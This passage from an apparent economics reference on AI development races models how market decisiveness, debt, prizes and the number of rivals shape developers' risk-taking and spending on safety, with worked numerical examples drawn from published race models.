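Suppose Developer A's model has a capability of 1. Developer B can build a model with a capability of 0.5 for certain, or try a new method that produces a capability of 1.5 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. B's average capability is 0.5 either way.

In a share contest with m = 1, B gets a third of the market by using the safe method. The new method works a third of the time, giving B 60 percent of the market if it works and nothing if it fails, or 20 percent on average. If the leader takes the whole market, B gets nothing with the safe method but wins everything a third of the time with the new one.

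| Decisiveness | B's share with the safe method | B's average share with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| m = 2 | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| m = 3 | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| m = 5 | 3.0% | 29.5% |
| Leader takes all | 0% | 33.3% |

B does better by gambling once m is above about 1.8, because in a steeper contest a developer with half its rival's capability earns so little that it has almost nothing to lose.

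### Where the payoff curve bends

With rivals' capabilities held fixed, variance in a developer's capability raises its average payoff when the curve relating capability to payoff bends upward. Each extra unit of capability then adds more to the payoff than the one before, so a small rise in capability adds more than an equal fall takes away. Variance lowers the average payoff when the curve bends downward.

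In the ratio form, if B's capability is x times A's, its share is xᵐ/(1 + xᵐ). The slope of this curve is

m·xᵐ⁻¹ / (1 + xᵐ)²

The curve bends upward until B reaches ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m) of A's capability, and downward after that. The switch comes at 58 percent of A's capability when m = 2, 79 percent when m = 3 and 99.5 percent when m = 20. When m is 1 or less, the curve bends downward everywhere, so B cannot gain on average from a gamble that leaves its average capability unchanged.

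B's market share at the switch is (m − 1)/(2m), regardless of the number of rivals. When m = 3, for example, a developer with less than a third of the market gains from small gambles. Four equal developers would each have a quarter, so all four would have a reason to gamble even though none is behind.

In the difference form, the curve for two developers is steepest when they are level and bends upward everywhere below that point. At any decisiveness above zero, the developer who is behind therefore gains on average from a gamble with an equal upside and downside, while the leader loses on average from such a gamble.

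Even in the ratio form with m = 1, a laggard may gamble if success multiplies its capability instead of adding to it. Suppose B's new method is equally likely to double its capability of 0.5 or halve it. Its share would be 50 percent or 20 percent, an average of 35 percent, which is slightly more than the third it would get without gambling. A would refuse the same gamble because its average share would fall from 66.7 to 65 percent, even though its average capability would rise from 1 to 1.25.

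### Risk as a way to avoid effort

Equal rivals may take risks for a different reason. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let competitors in Lazear and Rosen's tournament model choose both how hard they work and how much luck affects their output. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risk and make little effort.

*Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains why. When luck matters more, effort has less effect on who wins, so both competitors can work less. In the earlier example with prizes of $70 billion and $30 billion, doubling the standard deviation of luck halved the value of an extra point of capability. If costs rise with the square of capability, each developer then buys half as much capability for a quarter of the cost. Each still wins half the time, so both make more profit, but their customers get worse models.

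Overconfidence can reduce this kind of risk-taking, because developers that each wrongly believe they are the favourite may avoid gambles that could lose them an expected win. Hvide proposed discouraging such gambles by giving the highest prize to the competitor with the most moderate output. An employer could do that, but customers are unlikely to pay the most for a model of middling quality.

### Gambling until someone wins

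Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, studied a winner-take-all contest in which competitors choose only how long to gamble. Each starts with the same score and makes a series of bets that its rivals cannot see. It can stop at any time, but it goes bankrupt and must stop if its score reaches zero. The highest final score wins. Seel and Strack had in mind casino tournaments and fund managers competing for a promotion.

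Suppose two competitors, A and B, each start with 100 points and can make fair bets. If B stopped immediately, A could keep betting until it had either 101 points or none, and it would reach 101 about 99 percent of the time. So it is not an equilibrium for both to stop immediately. *Gambling in contests with random initial law* (Feng and Hobson, 2016) describes an equilibrium in which each competitor's final score is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice its starting score. A score of 150 then wins 75 percent of the time, and each extra point adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning, so neither competitor can gain by betting for longer or stopping sooner.

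Results become far more unequal with more competitors. Seel and Strack's formula implies that if ten competitors each start with 100 points, their average final score is still 100, but each has a 50% chance of finishing with fewer than 2.

Competitors gamble even when the odds are against them. If each bet moves the score by one point and wins 49.5 percent of the time, two competitors finish with about 91 points on average. If each bet wins only 45 percent of the time, they finish with about 98. Worse odds lead to smaller losses because competitors stop betting much sooner. An AI developer's investors might therefore lose more from slightly unpromising research projects than from obviously bad ones.

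A competitor that starts behind takes more risk. If B starts with 50 points and A with 100, B bets until it draws level or goes bankrupt. Once level, it follows the same strategy as A. With fair bets, B has a 50 percent chance of going bankrupt before it catches up. If each bet has only a 49.5 percent chance of winning, the chance of bankruptcy rises to 73 percent. In a proportional share contest, B could keep a third of the market without gambling.

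### Making second place worth having

Prizes for lower ranks reduce this gambling. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) extended Seel and Strack's model to contests that pay several ranks. They proved that competitors gamble for less time, on average, when prizes are more equal, and for the least time when everyone except the last-placed competitor receives the same prize.

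Suppose three competitors each start with 100 points and make fair bets. With a single prize, each has a 29 percent chance of losing at least three quarters of its points. The chance falls to 14 percent if prizes are in the ratio 60/30/10, and to 9 percent if first and second place receive equal prizes. With two equal prizes, a competitor only has to avoid finishing last, so a huge score is no better than a moderately good one.

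Safer results come with a lower top score, however. The best of the three scores averages 180 with a single prize but 135 with two equal prizes. Nutz and Zhang proved that winner-take-all always produces the highest top score on average, even when bets are unfavourable. When bets are favourable, it also produces the highest average score. A government that cared only about having the most capable model might therefore welcome the gambling.

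Companies in a winner-take-all race may still take the wrong amount of risk for society. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, examined patent races in which a discovery is equally likely to come a given amount of time before or after the average date. They found that companies' research in these races may be riskier than is best for society, but cannot be safer.

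A penalty for coming last can also discourage gambling. Gilpatric (2009) showed in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* that an organiser can control effort and risk separately by combining this penalty with a prize for coming first. With three equal competitors and symmetric luck, a penalty as large as the bonus for first place removes any reason to prefer more variance in results. A larger penalty gives competitors a reason to reduce that variance, while the total gap in rewards between first and last place still encourages effort.

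### When a share contest is not calm

The worked case supports the idea that developers gamble less in share contests than in winner-take-all races, but only if the payoff is not steep and the developer cares solely about its average revenue from one round of competition. Real developers compete repeatedly, and each result affects their position in the next round.

Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, modelled two competitors whose payoffs change smoothly with the size of the lead and stay within fixed limits, as market shares do. Each competitor can change how much luck affects the lead, but not how the lead moves on average. Even with smooth payoffs, patient competitors gamble when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

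Cabral (2000) explains the pattern in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, using a related model where the two rivals' payoffs always add up to the same total. A distant laggard already earns close to the minimum, so it can gain more by catching up than it can lose by falling further behind, while the opposite is true of the leader.

In Cabral's model, the laggard takes a risk by choosing a different research method from the leader. If both companies choose the same one of the two available methods, they succeed or fail together, so the gap between them cannot change. If they choose different methods, and each method works half the time, the gap has a one-in-four chance of narrowing and an equal chance of widening. The laggard therefore tries to differ from the leader, and the leader tries to copy the laggard.

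If one method is slightly better than another, a company far behind chooses it less often than the leader does, and so tends to fall further behind. A trailing AI developer might bet on an unusual model design because copying its rivals' proven design offers no chance of overtaking them. Cabral warns that the result may not hold for more than two companies.

Laggards may take even worse gambles if they are close to leaving the market. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a winner-take-all contest in which companies pay a continuing cost to compete and can drop out. A company that is behind takes the risky option however low its average return, and drops out if the gap becomes too large. The leader usually plays safe if the risky option is worse on average. If the risky option is moderately better than the safe one, but not good enough to justify the risk by itself, the leader takes it when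 its rival is close to giving up, hoping to force the rival out.

Debt can make a gamble attractive even in a proportional share contest. Suppose B, in the worked case, competes in a $10 billion market and owes $4 billion. The safe method brings in $3.33 billion, all of which goes to its lenders. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of bringing in $6 billion, which would leave B's owners with $2 billion after the debt is repaid, and otherwise brings in nothing. Gambling raises the owners' average payoff from zero to $0.67 billion, even though it lowers B's average revenue to $2 billion, because the lenders' average repayment falls from $3.33 billion to $1.33 billion. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

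Investors can have a similar effect if they favour the developer with the best model. At m = 1, the gamble reduces B's average revenue by $1.33 billion but gives it a one-in-three chance of leading. If taking the lead would bring funding worth more than $4 billion to B's owners, B would gamble even with no debt.

The share contest also leaves out companies' ability to change their prices and output once they know their research results. Tishler (2008), in *How risky should an R&D program be?*, compared research programmes with the same average outcome and found that a company should choose the riskiest one whatever its rival does. This holds whether companies compete by setting prices or by choosing how much to produce.

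A standard model of competition in output shows how this can happen. Suppose the market price is 100 minus the two companies' total output, and each company spends 40 to produce each unit. Each makes a profit of 400. If a research project is equally likely to cut one company's unit cost to 30 or raise it to 50, that company's profit becomes 711 or 178, an average of 444. The average rises because the company sells more units at a higher margin when its costs fall, and limits its losses by producing less when they rise. The proportional formula with fixed total revenue rules out this gain from gambling by assumption, so the example is serious evidence against the view that all market competition encourages companies to play safe.

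### Commercial risk and danger to others

A commercially risky project is not necessarily dangerous. If an unusual model design fails in the laboratory, the developer may lose its investment without harming anyone else. But skipping a security test can bring a predictable commercial benefit, such as an earlier release, while exposing outsiders to harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* separates the harm of losing the race from the shared hazard of losing control of an advanced AI system. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind sustained participants' incentive to choose unsafe development, but the risk fell only on the participant who took it.

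A single gamble can carry both kinds of risk. Suppose B's gamble has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost outsiders $200 billion, an average harm of $2 billion. At m = 3 in a $10 billion market, the gamble raises B's average revenue by $1.46 billion, all of it taken from A. B would take the gamble if it did not have to pay for the accident. At m = 1, the gamble lowers B's average revenue, so B would refuse it even if B cared nothing about outsiders.

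That protection disappears if the dangerous choice is certain to improve B's model. Suppose B could skip a safety test and use the time to raise its capability from 0.5 to 0.55. At m = 1, its share would rise from 33.3 to 35.5 percent, a gain worth about $215 million a year. B would have a commercial reason to skip the test at any decisiveness above zero.

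## What a safety precaution costs in lost market share

A developer that can win customers by skipping safety tests may still run some, because a disaster would hurt it too. How many it skips depends on how much market share it would lose by running each one. The best-known model of this choice covers the extreme case, in which the developer with even the smallest lead wins everything.

### When the smallest lead wins

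*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

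A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − η if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the teams' "enmity". A team does not care who wins when η = 0, but when η = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.2 to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. These are equal when s = 0.2/η, so the leader cannot choose a higher s without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. When η = 1, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent; when η = 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and the chance is 60 percent. Two equally capable teams take no precautions unless η is zero.

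Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. If two teams have maximum enmity and each one's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average risk of zero when neither team knows either capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both.

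Sharing the winnings makes this race safer because winning matters less, although the highest score still wins for certain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If companies value those donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half the prize halves the effective enmity. In the example with η = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level would double from 0.2 to 0.4.

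### Making the outcome less certain

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and score but lets luck affect who wins. In its model, two countries compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the difference form converts their scores into chances of winning. Only one country wins, so this is a lottery contest. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race.

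The difference is clearest when two countries know that they are level. Extra safety makes a country's own victory more likely to end well, but it also makes victory less likely. At a tie, a country wins half the time, and each unit of safety lowers its chance of winning by m/4. Losing to a rival with the same safety level costs it ηs. The two effects balance when

1/2 = (m/4)·ηs

so each country chooses s = 2/(mη), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With η = 0.9, both are completely safe at m = 2. Their safety level falls to 44 percent at m = 5 and 22 percent at m = 10. Since m and η are multiplied together, halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the decisiveness.

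Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They proved that when countries do not know their rival's capability, risk always rises with the decisiveness of the race, m, unless the risk is zero to begin with. When both capabilities are public, they proved only that risk is higher at very large m than at very small m. In their simulations of this case, risk rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m is above 20.

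Whether countries should reveal their capabilities also depends on m. A country that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety, but two that learn they are close have a strong reason. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. That threshold applies to the difference form and to their scale of capability, so it can't be used to judge a market where m = 6 in the ratio form.

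These results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety mattered as much as the winner's, two evenly matched countries with η = 0.9 and m = 5 would choose a safety level of 24 percent instead of 44 percent, because each would bear the burden of its own precautions while its rival shared more of the benefit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between two countries that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In this model, greater uncertainty about who would win also leads both countries to prefer a pause under a wider range of conditions. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing to a rival.

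Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb as a historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the US government could accurately forecast how long the work would take. It raised spending sharply and went ahead with the first test in 1945 despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example is weak evidence about decisiveness because the United States had also entered the war by 1942.

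### Splitting a budget between safety and capability

Unlike these countries, AI developers competing for customers divide revenue and can enlarge the market by building better systems. The following model includes both features. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published result.

Each of n developers has the same fixed resources. Developer i spends a share sᵢ on safety and the rest, 1 − sᵢ, on capability. A disaster would leave every developer with nothing, and the chance of avoiding one equals the developers' average safety share. Total revenue is V multiplied by their average capability to the power b, so a higher b means that better models attract more new spending. Developer i's expected revenue is therefore

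(average of s) × V × (average of 1 − s)ᵇ × (1 − sᵢ)ᵐ / [(1 − s₁)ᵐ + … + (1 − sₙ)ᵐ]

If one developer moves a small amount of its resources from capability to safety, its expected revenue changes in three ways. When all developers start from the same s, the proportional changes per unit of resources moved are:

- **Avoided disaster:** the chance of avoiding a disaster rises by 1/(ns).
- **Lost market growth:** total revenue falls by b/(n(1 − s)).
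- **Share lost to rivals:** the developer's part of that revenue falls by m(n − 1)/(n(1 − s)).

In equilibrium, the gain equals the two losses. Multiplying everything by n(1 − s) gives

(1 − s)/s = b + m(n − 1)

and so

**s = 1/(1 + b + m(n − 1))**

If the developers chose s together, they could ignore the third effect, because any share that one loses goes to another. They would choose s = 1/(1 + b).

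With b = 1, two developers choosing jointly would spend half of all their resources on safety. Competition reduces this share to a third when m = 1 and a fifth when m = 3, and the share approaches zero as m grows. The last three columns of the table show how a developer's expected revenue changes at each equilibrium for each 1 percent of its resources that it moves to safety.

| Decisiveness | Resources spent on safety | Avoided disaster | Lost market growth | Share lost to rival |
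|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 50% | +1% | −1% | 0 |
| m = 1 | 33.3% | +1.5% | −0.75% | −0.75% |
| m = 3 | 20% | +2.5% | −0.625% | −1.875% |
| m = 20 | 4.5% | +11% | −0.52% | −10.48% |

The less developers put into safety, the more a little extra would help, so the developers in the last row are skipping very effective precautions. All of them would be better off with more safety. If the market would be worth $100 billion when developers spend all their resources on capability, each developer's expected revenue is $12.5 billion under the joint choice, $11.1 billion at m = 1, $8 billion at m = 3 and $2.2 billion at m = 20.

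The direction of these changes is more informative than the levels. The model assumes, for easy arithmetic, that a developer spending half its resources on safety still faces a 50 percent chance of disaster. The safety level the developers would choose jointly also doesn't account for harm to anyone else, so it may be far too low for society.

A larger b lowers safety whether or not developers compete, but it also reduces the effect of competition. With b = 4 and two developers, the developers would jointly choose to spend 20 percent of their resources on safety, and competition at m = 1 reduces this only to 16.7 percent. When b = 0, capability only moves customers between developers. They would jointly prefer to spend almost everything on safety, yet at m = 1 each spends half its resources on taking customers from the other.

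### Checking for large changes

The three effects balance only for small changes. At high m, a developer might still gain from a large change, such as abandoning safety to take most of the market. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studied groups that divide their resources between production and fighting, and found that this arrangement lasts only if decisiveness is low enough.

In the illustration, a large change in a developer's safety share does not raise its expected revenue. At m = 20, a developer that abandoned safety while its rival did not would increase its market share from 50 to 72 percent, but the chance of avoiding disaster would halve and its expected revenue would fall by 27 percent. Large changes do not raise expected revenue at any other m above zero either, because the logarithm of a developer's payoff is a concave function of its own safety share and so has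 only one peak.

This assumes that budgets are fixed and that a disaster wipes out everyone's revenue. If developers could also choose their total spending, a high m could again leave them with no stable set of budgets, as in the ordinary Tullock contest.

How risks combine matters less for the overall pattern. Suppose each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, and its safety share is its chance of not causing one. If b = 1, two developers choosing jointly would spend two thirds on safety. Competition reduces this to a half at m = 1 and a third at m = 3. Developers take more precautions than before because each one's carelessness does more damage, but they still take too few.

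*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption of fixed budgets. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and the ratio form with m = 1 determines who wins. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. If this effect is strong enough, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely because safety doesn't keep up with performance. A small subsidy to one developer can increase the danger for the same reason. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely because the other developers can barely compete, so the subsidised one can concentrate on safety.

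### The price of an extra month

Precautions often delay a developer's releases, and m determines how much market share the developer loses as a result. Suppose two developers, A and B, split a $10 billion market equally and their models improve by 5 percent a month. If A starts testing every model for an extra month, B's models will always be 5 percent better than A's.

| Decisiveness | A's lost revenue per year | Smallest risk that would justify the delay for A |
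|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | $0.12 billion | 2.4% |
| m = 5 | $0.61 billion | 12.1% |
| m = 20 | $2.26 billion | 45.3% |
| Leader takes all | $5 billion | None |

The last column assumes that the extra month would remove all risk of a disaster that would otherwise destroy the year's revenue. At m = 1, A would accept the delay to remove a 3 percent risk. At m = 5, it would release the model on time and accept that risk. If the leader took the whole market, A would not accept the delay unless disaster were otherwise certain, in which case it would have nothing to lose by delaying.

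A small precaution therefore costs a developer in a close contest much less when the payoff is smooth. But at m = 1, A would still refuse a delay that removes a 2 percent risk, even though the delay would make the two developers better off together. Total revenue is $10 billion with or without the delay, so B gains the $0.12 billion that A loses. B would also be safer, but A has no reason to count B's gains.

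Precautions can cost a developer with a large lead more when revenue varies smoothly with capability than when the winner takes everything. In Armstrong and colleagues' winner-take-all model, a developer that leads by at least η can choose complete safety and still win. In a contest for market share, even a developer that is far ahead loses some revenue for any capability it gives up.

### Acting alone and acting together

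In the illustration with m = 1, b = 1 and two developers, B's best reply to A's safety share is

s_B = (1 − s_A)/2

If A raises its safety share from a third to a half, B lowers its own from a third to a quarter, partly because A's precautions have already made disaster less likely. Average safety rises from 33.3 to 37.5 percent, half as much as it would have if B had not responded. A's expected revenue falls from $11.1 billion to $9.4 billion, while B's rises to $14.1 billion.

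If a rule required both developers to spend at least half their resources on safety, each would spend exactly half. They would keep equal market shares, and each would expect $12.5 billion. A would lose $1.7 billion by taking this precaution alone but gain $1.4 billion if B had to take it too.

Gan's model suggests that developers may take too few precautions even when the contest has no effect on them (m = 0). In the illustration, developers at m = 0 make the joint choice because they share both the benefits of a bigger market and the danger. In Gan's model, each of three labs keeps the whole benefit of finishing its own work earlier but bears only a third of the danger that its haste adds. The probability of catastrophe at m = 0 is 12 percent, compared with 75 percent in the baseline race and 6 percent if the labs choose one pace together.

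Removing the contest thus eliminates about 91 percent of the difference between racing and coordination. But if each lab first had to count all the danger it creates, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then eliminate only 39 percent of the original difference. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger is more willing to take risks for a commercial prize.

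The second complication is that a rule about safety spending may not limit speed. The labs in Gan's model also use computing power to serve customers, and they can move that power to research. If a rule raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development, so each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

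## Adding a decisive prize to market share

A developer with the second-best model may keep most of its customers but miss something that only the leader gets, such as an exclusive government contract. The payoff is then a hybrid in which every developer that stays in business gets its market share and the leader also gets a prize.

### A prize worth a tenth of the market

In the illustration where developers split their resources between safety and capability, a single rule divided all the revenue. Suppose instead that a fraction d of the revenue follows a much steeper rule, with decisiveness M, while the rest still follows the ordinary rule with decisiveness m. When developers are level, a small gain in capability raises a developer's part of each pot in proportion to that pot's decisiveness. The whole payoff therefore has a local decisiveness of

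(1 − d)m + dM

and the equilibrium safety share becomes

s = 1/(1 + b + (n − 1)[(1 − d)m + dM])

With two developers, b = 1 and m = 1, each spends a third of its resources on safety if there is no prize. If a rule with M = 10 allocates a tenth of the revenue, local decisiveness rises from 1 to 1.9 and the safety share falls to about 26 percent. Though only a tenth of the revenue, the prize accounts for more than half of the competitive pressure. The table assumes, as before, a market worth $100 billion when developers spend everything on capability.

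| Part of revenue in the prize (M = 10) | Local decisiveness | Resources spent on safety | Expected revenue for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33.3% | $11.1 billion |
| 10% | 1.9 | 25.6% | $9.5 billion |
| 20% | 2.8 | 20.8% | $8.2 billion |
| 50% | 5.5 | 13.3% | $5.8 billion |

Near a tie, a prize half as large but twice as decisive has almost the same effect, because the effect depends on the product of size and decisiveness, dM.

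A very steep prize can leave the developers with no stable choice. If a tenth of the revenue is awarded with M = 20, the formula gives each developer a safety share of 20.4 percent and expected revenue of $8.12 billion. But either developer could increase its expected revenue to $8.16 billion by raising its safety share to about 40 percent. It would almost certainly lose the prize, and its share of the ordinary market would fall from 50 to 43 percent. However, the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 20 to 30 percent.

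The new position is not stable either. The remaining contender could raise its safety share to about 29 percent and still be nearly sure of the prize. Its rival would then gain by cutting its own share to about 23 percent and taking the prize back.

This breakdown does not happen when one rule divides everything, even at m = 20, because a developer that falls behind loses nearly all its revenue. In the hybrid case, it can still earn revenue from the smooth part of the market. Market share can therefore support a developer that drops out of the race for the lead, but in this example only when the prize is steep enough (M above about 19) to make competing for it very costly.

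### How much of the temptation comes from the prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game that combines market share with a final prize. In each round, two companies choose safe or unsafe development. A safe company advances one step and pays for its precautions, while an unsafe company advances further and pays nothing. The companies divide a market in proportion to their speed, and the one ahead at the end wins the prize.

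*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5 steps. A company's payoff in each round is:

- **Both safe:** 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1
- **Safe against an unsafe rival:** 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6
- **Unsafe against a safe rival:** 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4
- **Both unsafe:** 4 × 1/2 = 2

These payoffs take the ratio form of a share contest with m = 1 and speed in place of capability, minus the safety cost. The prize is worth 100, and the companies split it if they tie. A lead of half a step wins all of it, so this part of the payoff is winner-take-all.

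The race lasts nine rounds on average. Against a rival that is always safe, a company earns 59 by always being safe and 121.6 by always being unsafe, if nothing goes wrong. Of the 62.6 difference, 50 comes from winning the prize outright instead of sharing it, 9 from avoiding the safety cost, and only 3.6 from taking market share.

However, a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback equals a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the company was unsafe. The last row of the table uses the experiment's own payoffs. The other rows show the game recalculated without the prize, the safety cost or both. All of them assume that each company makes the same choice in every round.

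| What is at stake | Safety is the best reply to a safe rival if the maximum risk is above | Unsafe development is the best reply to an unsafe rival if the maximum risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Market share only | 17% | 20% |
| Market share and safety cost | 58% | 70% |
| Market share and prize | 44% | 79% |
| All three | 51% | 92% |

If companies compete only for market share, unsafe development stops being worthwhile at fairly low risks. Adding the prize makes it worthwhile at much higher risks. But the safety cost also has a large effect, since it takes half of what a safe company earns when its rival is also safe. The full game therefore combines the effects of expensive precautions and a prize for the leader, and cannot by itself show how much harm the prize does.

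The prize also has one opposite effect. When precautions are costly, adding it lowers the first threshold from 58 to 51 percent, because a company that could share the prize safely has more to lose by taking risks. A setback now destroys the prize as well as the market revenue.

Once companies can change their behaviour between rounds, always being safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks in the experiment (10, 60 and 90 percent). A rival could develop unsafely once and safely from then on, and it would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize while running only a small risk.

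### A prize that is near or far away

The prize matters less when companies must wait longer for it. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market is worth 4 per round. If safe companies need 100 rounds to reach the end, the prize averages 100 per round, which is 25 times the market's value. If they need a million rounds, it averages 0.01 per round and hardly matters.

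When the prize is near, two unsafe companies share it 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones. They are better off being safe only if

1.5 × (1 − risk) < 1

which means that the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But an unsafe company beats a safe one to the whole prize. Suppose a company is equally likely to face either kind of rival. By being safe it gets half the prize or nothing, and by being unsafe it gets the whole prize or half of it, 1.5 times as fast, unless it suffers a setback. Safety pays better only if the risk is above 78 percent.

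Companies in the model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so at risks between 33 and 78 percent they become unsafe even though they would all earn more if they were all safe. Han and colleagues found that unsafe companies dominate at a risk of 60 percent when the prize is near, while safe companies and those that copy their rival's last move dominate when it is far away.

They also concluded that when the prize is far away, companies can be too cautious and regulators might need to encourage risk-taking. That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the companies' average payoff. In the model, a company's accident harms only itself or, in an extension, other companies in the race. Counting harm to the public would greatly weaken the case for encouraging risk.

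*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for larger groups, in which the market is still worth 4 however many companies share it. Five safe companies would each earn 0.8 per round and pay 1 for safety, so they would lose money until one of them won the prize. Adding companies to this game therefore makes safety harder to afford as well as increasing competition.

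### What the loser keeps

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies a similar payoff to two countries choosing between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, which is equivalent to giving both countries 1 − W and the winner an additional prize of W. A catastrophe gives each country −C, so at C = 1 it is as bad as winning safely is good.

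Suppose the countries are level and the model's technological uncertainty is at the lower of its two plotted settings. If one country races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent, but winning this way carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It is better off keeping to the pause if

C ≥ 2.59W − 1

If its rival is already racing, pausing means an 82 percent chance of losing. It is then better off pausing only if

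C ≥ 9.86W − 1

| Winner's advantage | How bad a catastrophe must be to keep both countries pausing | How bad it must be for a country to pause while its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

When C falls between the values in the two columns, there is one equilibrium where both countries pause and another where both race, so the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to pause. Letting the loser keep more makes a pause easier to sustain. If W is below about 0.39, two evenly matched countries would keep to a pause even if a catastrophe were no worse for them than getting nothing.

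A country that is 0.2 ahead on the model's scale of capability wins 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, and it has no reason to break a mutual pause. The country that is behind still has a reason to break it unless C is at least 3.6 when W = 1, or at least 2.2 when W = 0.7. A smaller prize therefore helps most by keeping the country that is behind in the pause.

The model ends when one country succeeds, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In reality, as the paper acknowledges, a losing country might keep developing its own system and later cause a catastrophe.

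### What would make a lab wait another month

The three labs in Gan's model also have a hybrid payoff. Each lab that survives to the end keeps a fixed value, and one also wins a commercial prize, which arriving earlier makes more likely. A lab's expected payoff is

(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × (discount for delay) × (fixed value + prize × chance of winning it)

Gan defines the hurdle as the amount of danger an extra month of delay would have to remove for a lab to accept the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 means about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

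In the baseline, the prize makes up half of the total value. A lab that arrives a month later than planned loses 0.25 percent of its payoff because the money comes later, and about 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. To make up for this, the delay would have to remove 2.75 percentage points of hazard. But each lab creates only a third of the total danger, so one lab's delay removes a third as much hazard as the same delay by all three. A racing lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would remove three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points. In general, the hurdle is

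n·r + m(n − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's part of the total value. The contest appears as m(n − 1), as it does in the illustration with safety budgets, but here it affects only the prize.

If a common rule sets one pace for all the labs, none can gain on the others, and they lose only 0.25 percent from a month's delay. They accept the delay whenever it removes more danger than that.

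| Situation | Hurdle, points per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it creates | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest (m = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The research shares look extreme because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so only a tiny research share delays a lab for long. Halving a lab's research share from 50 to 25 percent delays its finish by only about four months, since the lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

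Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if labs already count all the danger they create. The order matters because the hurdle is the private gain from speed, which the contest increases, multiplied by the number of labs among which the danger is divided. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

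### Scenario inputs

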